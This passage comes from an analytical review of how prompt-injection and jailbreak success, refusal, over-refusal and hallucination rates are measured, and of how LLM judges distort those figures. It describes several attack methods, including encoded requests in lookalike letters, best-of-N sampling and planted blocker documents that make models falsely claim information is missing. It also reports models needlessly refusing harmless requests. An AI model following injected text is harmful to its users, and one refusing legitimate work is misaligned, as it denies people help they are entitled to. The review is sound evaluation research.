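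The same study found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 66.7% for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. An average over all tasks therefore depends partly on how precisely the tasks are worded.

### Current models

Developers of the leading models now report very low attack success rates in some settings. The Decoder summarises the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

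According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The first figure suggests great progress since the models in Geng and colleagues' study, though the tests differ. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, nearly 3% of indirect injections succeed. Both companies released newer models in November.

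Results for a single model can vary enormously with the test, as the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| LivePI, an indirect injection benchmark | 10.7% |
| Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |

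The LivePI result comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores. The other results come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card. On LivePI, Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of the five models listed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 29.6%.

If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 98% after 20 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

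None of these figures measures how often the agent finished the user's task, and a test by the security company Reco suggests that this omission matters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 spotted an injected instruction, it usually declined to follow it and described the problem. Reco sells security products and designed the test itself, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But users who get an empty response don't know what went wrong, whereas an explanation lets them remove the injected text and try again.

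## Does a higher refusal rate show that instruction following has got worse?

Adversarial text can raise a model's refusal rate for several reasons. The model may have become worse at following instructions, but it may also be recognizing more harmful requests or have trouble processing its input, or a separate filter may be blocking more. To tell which, researchers need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones and examine the replies.

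### What a refusal can mean

Suppose a user pastes in the swimming pool's notice and asks when the closure ends, but the model doesn't give a date. At least four things could have happened.

| Cause | What the user might see | Has the model failed to follow the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | "I can't help with this request." | Yes, because the request is harmless |
| Unreadable input | "This text seems to be garbled." | Only if the model should have been able to read it |
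| Missing evidence | "The notice doesn't give an end date." | Not if that is true |
| A separate filter | An error message | The application has failed, but the model may never have seen the request |

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of refusals from linguists' work on how people say no. The taxonomy first records whether the reply does the task fully, partly or not at all, regardless of what the reply announces, since a model can say it won't help and then help. If the reply doesn't do the task, the taxonomy records the reason given: a lack of ability or access (capacity), the model's own rules (policy), something wrong with the request (ethics), or no reason at all (a bare refusal).

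The team sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used an LLM judge to label the replies. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited capacity. In another 2% of cases a safety filter returned an error, which the taxonomy doesn't cover because the model wrote nothing.

These shares come only from harmful prompts, so they probably don't apply to refusals of harmless ones, where missing information should be a more common reason. The stated reason may also be wrong. Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents made models say that information was missing when other documents contained it. A bare refusal doesn't show its cause, which matters especially for older models because 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare.

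Some scoring rules also count other kinds of response as refusals. The tests of StruQ and SecAlign counted any response without a readable answer as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that standard evaluations often count clarifying questions as refusals too.

### Harmful and harmless requests, plain and encoded

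Some attackers disguise harmful requests by encoding them, for example in a cipher or unusual characters. Researchers who test these attacks usually send only harmful requests and treat a high refusal rate as a sign of safety. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of eleven papers on such attacks reported how often models refused harmless encoded requests.

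They ran the missing test on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The main encoding swaps some letters for near-identical ones from another alphabet, so the text looks normal to a person but the model receives different tokens. A template around the text includes a notice that it is encoded. They used an LLM judge to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

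The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the matched harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: encoded | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
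| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Llama ranks first if the models are compared only by their refusal rates for encoded harmful requests, at 0.99, with the others close behind. But it refused almost every encoded request, harmful or not. It accepted 90 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text and only one when they were encoded.

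On harmful requests, the highest and lowest refusal rates among the four models differed by 0.57 in plain text but only 0.08 when the requests were encoded. Four identical models would typically show a gap of about 0.04 by chance alone, so we can barely use the encoded results to rank the models. On harmless requests, the gap grew from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 when encoded.

### How much of this did the template cause?

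Unlike the plain prompts, the encoded prompts contain altered letters and a template. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added a control that put unaltered text in the same template. The table comes from a new run of all three versions, so some figures differ slightly from those above. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmless requests, followed by the harm gap.

| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and altered letters |
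|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.16 | 0.99 / −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.16 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 / 0.36 | 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.27 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the template. The model refused 83% of harmless requests that it could read, apparently because they were labelled as encoded in the prompt. Tülu's loss also came mainly from the template, and the further loss from altered letters could be due to chance. Only the altered letters affected Qwen.

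Mistral's results are harder to interpret. The template made it refuse more harmful requests, which widened the harm gap, and the letters then narrowed it. The widening could be due to chance, and many of Mistral's replies to the template-only prompts quoted the request, which the team's checks couldn't distinguish from merely repeating it. Still, someone comparing only plain and encoded prompts would have attributed all four results to the letters, which would have been mostly wrong for Llama and Tülu.

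### Could the models read the requests?

A model might refuse a request because it can't read it, so the team asked the models to decode the text and restate it. With the lookalike letters, all four models could do this for 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. For three of them, the rate for harmless requests was within two points of the rate for harmful ones. Tülu restated 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. Llama's refusals therefore weren't due to unreadable text.

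Mistral couldn't decode any of the second encoding, a bold mathematical alphabet, and refused all 200 requests. Its harm gap would be zero, the same as Llama's with lookalike letters, but only Mistral's would be due to a reading failure, so the team was right not to report it.

The other three models could read the bold alphabet, and their results were less extreme. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.18. Qwen's gap was 0.77, close to its plain-text result, and Tülu's was 0.38. The complete collapse therefore occurred in only one model with one encoding. Five other encodings failed the team's checks on most or all of the models, either because the models couldn't read them or because too many replies just repeated the text.

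### What happened during training

Tülu 3's developers released the model as it stood after each stage of post-training, so researchers can compare versions that started from the same weights. The first stage trains on example replies, the second on pairs of better and worse replies, and the third uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
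|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| **Plain harm gap** | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| **Encoded harm gap** | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded harmless requests fell by 31 points, a large improvement for users. Refusals of encoded harmful requests, the usual measure, fell by only five points, which could be chance. Someone looking only at that measure would have missed the improvement and, if anything, concluded that the model had become slightly less safe.

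The team stresses that training didn't close the distance between plain and encoded text. In absolute terms this is true, since the harm gap was 0.35 lower for encoded text after the first stage and 0.34 lower after the last. But the encoded gap rose from just over a third of the plain gap to well over half, so the phrase "does not repair it" in one of the paper's headings seems a little harsh.

### When a repeated prompt counts as a refusal

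Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. The most important fault for a refusal rate was in the judge's instructions, which classed irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the encoded text as refusals. When the team gave the judge 1,500 pieces of encoded text as if they were replies, it labelled every one a refusal.

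This affects many replies. Two other language models reviewed a sample of 200 and, after weighting, one classed 63% of the replies the judge had labelled refusals as repetition or irrelevance, and the other classed 49% that way. These replies do fail to follow the instruction, but a "refusal rate" that includes them partly measures off-task output, so it is a less accurate measure of how often the model declined.

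The main result holds despite this problem. With lookalike letters, Llama repeated the text in 11 of its replies to harmful requests and 26 of its replies to harmless ones, and leaving out these replies changed its harm gap by only 0.002. But for two other encodings tried on the Tülu versions, the harm gap changed by up to 0.52 depending on how the team treated repeated text.

The study had other faults that would be easy to repeat elsewhere. A judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests, which contained no attack, so the team reports no attack success rates. A strict matching rule counted hundreds of slightly imperfect decodings as failures to read the text. The researchers also had to withdraw an early conclusion about training because they had measured refusals only on encoded text, with no plain-text baseline.

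The study has other substantial limits. All four models are small and open, only one encoding worked for all of them, and each rate is based on 100 requests. The team also chose its encodings and thresholds using the same 200 requests on which it reports results. Repeating a run changed the harm gap by 0.01 to 0.06, so chance could explain small differences between models but not Llama's collapse.

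### Should a model refuse encoded text?

Few ordinary users write in lookalike letters, so refusing such text might be sensible. The team takes no position on this, but says the objection doesn't affect its claim about measurement. It argues that a test can't show whether the models recognise harm if it gives nearly the same score to a model with a harm gap of 0.61 and one with a harm gap of zero.

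That reply works for the claim they make, but it doesn't settle whether Llama's refusals are failures to follow instructions. That depends on what the developer wants. If a bank tells its chatbot to reject all encoded messages, the rule should produce a harm gap of zero. Llama's refusals in the template-only test are harder to defend because the requests were in plain English, although a prompt that wrongly describes plain English as encoded does look like a trick.

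### Refusal as a detector of harm

The harm gap is an old statistic under a new name. Think of refusal as a medical test, with harmful requests as the sick patients. The test's sensitivity is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless requests it lets through. Youden's J, a standard score for such tests, combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

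= harmful refusal rate + (1 − harmless refusal rate) − 1

= harmful refusal rate − harmless refusal rate

For Llama in plain text, this is 0.92 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.82, the same as its harm gap. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random.

J mixes two things, however: how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and how ready it is to refuse in general. Signal detection theory separates them:

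d′ = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(harmful refusal rate) + z(harmless refusal rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower threshold c means the model refuses more readily. If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, its d′ is 2 and its harm gap is 68 points. If it then starts refusing much more readily, the rates might rise to 99.4% and 69%. Its d′ would still be about 2, but its harm gap would shrink to about 30 points.

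The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Under encoding, Mistral's harm gap fell by only 0.09, which could be chance, but its d′ fell from about 2 to about 1. The starting d′ is rough because Mistral refused only one plain harmless request. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 63%, a large change that the harm gap alone does not show.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report an even clearer case in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached a blank white image to text requests, which leaves the task unchanged. With the image, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 23.0% on harmless requests and from 71.0% to 89.2% on harmful ones, so its harm gap stayed at about 65 points. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 model settings they tested, making ten stricter and seven looser.

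System prompts also mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering, but the kind of prompt had a much smaller effect on d′. More specific prompts also raised refusals without reliably improving d′. The evidence on the three commercial models is thin because each answered only about 30 of the requests used for this analysis.

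A lower refusal rate can be just as ambiguous. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should, d′ barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek models (1.27 and 1.32), but the newer model was more likely to act whether or not it should.

### Ranking models on biology questions

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings by refusal rate with rankings by J. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task but use different target proteins. The harmless version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version uses one from a tightly regulated organism or a toxin. In May 2026 they sent each prompt five times to 19 models. Another 15 prompts contained requests that any model should refuse.

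The table shows eight of the models in order of overall refusal rate. The first J compares dual-use prompts with harmless ones, and the second compares the 15 clearly harmful prompts with the same harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
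| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished between the prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate but first by both versions of J.

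The choice between the two versions of J greatly affects the scores of some other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on the first version and extremely well on the second. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first because it is harder, but it treats dual-use prompts as ones a model ought to refuse, even though they have a legitimate research purpose. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. J depends on requests being correctly labelled as harmful or harmless, and no expert judged which of these refusals were warranted, so Gemini's low score might partly reflect good judgement.

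Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.5 had answered, and answered in one where Opus 4.5 had refused. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so those refusals couldn't rise, but refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled. Researchers working on human proteins got less help, with no measured gain in safety.

A higher refusal rate may not mean the model itself has changed, because the benchmark counts blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. Of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals, 99.8% carried the same "safety policy" label. The team takes this as a sign of standard refusal messages and interprets the result as describing Anthropic's service, including any filters, rather than the model alone.

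The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies as refusals, but the published tables count direct and indirect refusals. In a smaller follow-up with different judges, one judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it scored, including long technical answers. The team noticed this and left that label out of the follow-up's refusal rates.

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

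If a model refuses many harmless requests, does it at least comply with fewer harmful ones? Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
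| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata did badly on both errors and Qwen did well on both. Across all the models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how it responds to harmful requests.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata. In the published OR-Bench figures, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe replies is about −0.02 with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. Among the other models, those that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe replies, though with so few models even this could be chance. The safer conclusion is that one error rate does not always predict the other, as Airavata and Qwen show, so researchers have to measure both.

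Refusals are easier to score than harmful compliance. Two LLM judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for the models' over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, mostly because the judges treated partial help and disclaimers differently.

### Would the model accept a paraphrase?

When a model refuses a harmless request but accepts the same request in other words, the wording probably caused the refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this on harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model had refused. Replacing one risky-sounding word with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, though they still refused most of the prompts. Replacing a neutral word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

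The framing of a question can affect refusal rates much more. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused to recommend local services when the question asked for a list. When it asked for advice or asked about trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. A list commits the model to less than advice does, so these questions aren't strict paraphrases.

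*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests about criminal matters when the prompt claimed legal authority, such as a lawyer's. Reworded versions of the claim still raised refusals, so the models seem to have reacted to its meaning rather than its exact wording.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tried to measure how inconsistently models refuse. They collected about 10,000 harmless-seeming prompts, grouped into paraphrases, and compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often, 4.65% and 4.66% of the time, but their "confusion rates" were 40.88% and 0.40%.

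The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose score passes a chosen threshold. The score combines differences in the tokens' meanings, their probabilities and the prompts' perplexity, with perplexity alone given half the weight. The rate doesn't count contradictions, so these figures don't show that Mistral contradicts itself a hundred times as often as Qwen. The five accepted prompts come from the whole collection, so they needn't be paraphrases of the refused one. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by keywords. Their argument that models with equal refusal rates can behave differently is sound, but counting how often a model accepts one paraphrase and refuses another would be better evidence for it.

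### When a rise in refusals is evidence of degradation

A higher refusal rate shows that instruction following has got worse only if the refused requests are harmless and within the model's job, and the altered prompts pass the test of task preservation. The agents in OffTopicEval, for example, were supposed to refuse harmless questions on other subjects. A rise in refusals of harmful requests is not evidence of degradation, and a rise across a mixture of harmful and harmless requests is ambiguous.

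To show that instruction following has got worse, researchers need the refusal rate on the same requests without the adversarial text, and enough repeated runs to show that the difference isn't chance. They also need to check which replies were counted as refusals. Repeating the prompt, producing irrelevant text and returning an empty reply are different kinds of failure, while a clarifying question or a truthful statement that information is missing may not be a failure. If the model can't read the altered text, the test measures its ability to read that text rather than to follow instructions. If a filter blocked the request, the user still gets no answer, but it's the filter that needs fixing.

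Once these conditions hold, the loss in instruction following is the rise in refusals of harmless requests. The harm gap and d′ can't replace that figure, as the results for Mistral and Kimi-VL show, but together with the results on harmful requests they help explain it. If d′ is steady, the model has become more cautious about all requests, and a different system prompt might undo some of the damage. If d′ has collapsed, as Llama's did, the model is no longer responding to what the request asks for.

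Llama's result meets nearly all of these conditions: the requests were harmless, the model could read them, a plain baseline exists, and the refusals remain after removing repeated text. The only open question is whether the developer wanted the model to answer encoded text. A steady refusal rate is even weaker evidence that instruction following hasn't got worse, because the soft failures that DEJA caused hardly registered as refusals.

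## How reliable are hallucination and off-task rates as measures?

A model that refuses more questions has fewer chances to invent an answer, so its hallucination rate can fall during an attack that makes it much less useful. The rate also depends on what researchers divide by, what they count as a hallucination, and how well their judge handles the odd responses that attacks produce. Off-task rates have the same weaknesses.

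### The choice of denominator

Suppose a team asks a model 100 questions, all answerable from a supplied text, with and without an attack.

| Response | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | 33 |
| Invented | 20 | 15 |
| Refused | 5 | 40 |
| Off-task | 3 | 12 |

The hallucination rate falls from 20% to 15% as a share of all questions, but rises from 21% (20 of 95) to 25% (15 of 60) as a share of the questions the model didn't refuse. The first rate is the chance that a question gets an invented answer. The second is the chance that an answer the model gives is invented, which matters more to a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

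A reader who saw only the fall to 15% might think the attack had made the model more careful, while the rise to 25% alone doesn't show that fewer users now get invented answers. Neither figure shows that correct answers fell by more than half, so the team needs to report refusals and invented answers together. The off-task rate also depends on the denominator, rising to 12% of all questions or 20% of those not refused.

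Published benchmarks use different denominators. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions when it calculates how often models get the basic facts about a subject wrong. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides the number of incorrect responses that aren't refusals by the number of all incorrect responses, including refusals. In the invented test, that rate would fall from 82% (23 of 28) to 40% (27 of 67), which would look like a large improvement.

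Readers can sometimes work out the denominator from the results. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate can't be a share of all questions. It can't be a share of attempted questions either, because at most 19% of the answers would then be correct. It makes sense only as a share of the questions GPT-5 didn't get right.

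Assuming every response was correct, wrong or an abstention, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and declined 12%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, answered about 22% wrongly and declined 62%. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but when the models answered, they were wrong about equally often (58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5).

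Another option is a combined score. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which simplifies to:

F-score = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + refused)

If off-task responses count as wrong, this score falls from 74% to 41% in the hypothetical test. The drop shows that performance got worse but not why. The score also gives a wrong answer twice the weight of a refusal, which won't suit every application. A hospital, for example, might accept many refusals to avoid one made-up dose.

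### False refusals and missed refusals

To catch both needless refusals and invented answers, a test needs some questions the model should answer and others it should refuse. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *RefusalBench*, for question answering from supplied passages. It is unrelated to the biology benchmark of the same name.

The first test set was built from 100 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that answered it. Language models altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six problems, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false assumption. Each problem came in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength and refuse at the other two. Four language models had to approve every item, which left 1,600. A second set of 1,506 items used ten passages per question.

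The false refusal rate is the share of answerable items that a model refuses, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable items that it answers. These are some of the results with one passage:

| Model | False refusals | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

The two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 across the models, so models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer barely changed its results.

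The prompt may have encouraged refusals, because it told models to answer only if the passages alone supported a complete answer and listed seven refusal codes. Some items were also faulty. An expert checked 180 items from each set and rejected about 7% of those with one passage and 12% of those with ten passages.

The abstract reports that refusal accuracy fell below 50% with several passages. That measure requires the model to give the right reason for refusing, so it understates how often models refused. GPT-4o's refusal accuracy was 39.9%, but the published breakdown implies that it refused about 94% of the unanswerable items. Amazon's Nova-Premier had a more serious problem, because it answered 53.7% of the unanswerable items. The paper also reports Nova-Premier's missed refusals as 37.6% of all responses.

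Given ten passages, GPT-4o had the highest share of answers fully supported by the relevant passages, at 95.9%. But it answered only 49 of roughly 450 answerable items, while Nova-Premier answered 357. Wrong answers to answerable items made up less than 3.4% of any model's responses, and Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding whether to answer. This result is partly because they chose questions that leading models had already answered well.

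A hallucination rate can include correct answers if it counts every failure to abstain. The "Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain" rate in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts any answer given from a misleading passage. The paper reports the correct answers separately, but a reader who saw only the main rate would take them for hallucinations.

### Wrong answers and disobedient ones

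Suppose a user asks how many days a swimming pool will be closed, based only on a notice that gives the dates as 3 to 14 March inclusive. A model that subtracts 3 from 14 and replies "11" has followed the instruction but miscounted, because the closure lasts 12 days. If the user instead asks for the capital of Australia, based only on a passage that doesn't mention it, a model that replies "Canberra" is correct but has not followed the instruction.

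If a reply makes a false claim that the supplied text doesn't support, both an accuracy score and a check for support in the text will penalise it. If the unsupported claim happens to be true, only the support check will. Neither score separates a mistake from disobedience. Off-task rates raise a similar problem because they depend on which question the model answers, so a wrong answer to the user's question counts as on task and any answer to a planted question counts as off task, even a correct one.

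In *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of correct answers that didn't depend on the text. They converted 12 datasets into multiple-choice questions and corrupted a growing share of the words until ChatGPT changed its answer. ChatGPT sometimes still chose correctly when they had corrupted or deleted the whole passage. They concluded that it had probably memorised some of the test data.

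General knowledge or luck could also explain some of these answers. One question is whether Antarctica is a good place for Groundhog Day, which most people could answer without the passage. ChatGPT's answers withstood the most corruption on a set of true-or-false claims, where a guess is right about half the time. The model was also instructed to choose the option it thought correct, not to rely only on the passage, so answering from memory didn't break the instructions. Doing so would have broken them in Muhamed and colleagues' test, which forbade outside knowledge.

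Researchers can check whether a model used the passage by asking the same questions without it. If the model still answers correctly, researchers can't tell from that question whether it used the passage. They can also change a fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes with it.

### When are two rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity).

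Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks, with success rates of 89% and 31%, failed the first condition. For the first jailbreak, the original researchers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and scored the most promising one. For the second, they had scored a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each harmful request from a small Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak but with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful.

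Hallucination rates fail the first condition if studies use different denominators, or if only some of them count "unable to answer" as a hallucination.

The second condition depends on the judge and on the test items. One widely cited jailbreak study included ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A hallucination test has a similar fault if a supposedly unanswerable question has an answer.

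### How judge errors create or hide an effect

A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some hallucinations, and it wrongly flags some good responses. The rate it reports depends on both:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If an attack makes responses longer, stranger or more hesitant, it can change the judge's error rates as well as the model's behaviour. These figures are invented:

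| Condition | True hallucination rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Attack A | 20% | 90% | 20% | 34% |
| Attack B | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Attack A seems to raise the hallucination rate by 12 points, although the model hallucinates no more than before. Attack B doubles the true hallucination rate but seems to have almost no effect.

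A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different measured attack success rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successes on the first system and 90% on the second, with false alarm rates of 16% and 30%.

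If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that dates from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For attack A, this gives (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%, which is correct. But the team must estimate the judge's error rates from attacked responses that people have labelled. If it used error rates from clean responses instead, the corrected rate for attack A would be 34%, and the false effect would grow from 12 points to 14. For attack B, the corrected rate would be 21%, and the real effect would stay hidden.

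Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data when comparing two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 points. The judge's Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than guessing. A method calibrated separately for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

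Fiedler compared different models, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model's clean and attacked responses. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model and to make weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models. A study of attacks should do the same for each condition.

### Judges on garbled, hesitant and off-task responses

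The most worrying evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests. Four open models produced the responses under five kinds of attack, one of which only repeated the request. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right.

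The errors also changed which attack looked strongest. Best-of-N generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to select responses that the judge has wrongly rated as harmful. In one example, correcting the errors moved it from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest.

That near-chance accuracy applies only to attacked responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. People labelled only these, so the sample left out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The judges also assessed harm, not invented or off-task content.

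Garbled responses cause similar errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judge counted responses containing only special tokens as successful jailbreaks until the researchers filtered them out.

Judges do much better when they can compare a response with a known answer. In *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of planted documents, the judge agreed with people 96.43% of the time on whether responses to HotpotQA questions gave the correct answer. But *The RAT* (2026) found that its judges on HotpotQA passed many responses they should have failed, and so overestimated success. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge will be reliable in their experiment just because one was reliable on the same dataset in another study.

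A judge model that usually agrees with people can also make errors that fall mostly in one direction. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with people on 95.3% of 1,853 answers and missed almost none of the wrong ones. However, it marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. An attack that made a model more hesitant could therefore raise its measured hallucination rate even if the model fabricated nothing more. The judge's true error rate may be higher, because the researchers had already discarded responses that it called hallucinated at first and factual on a second check.

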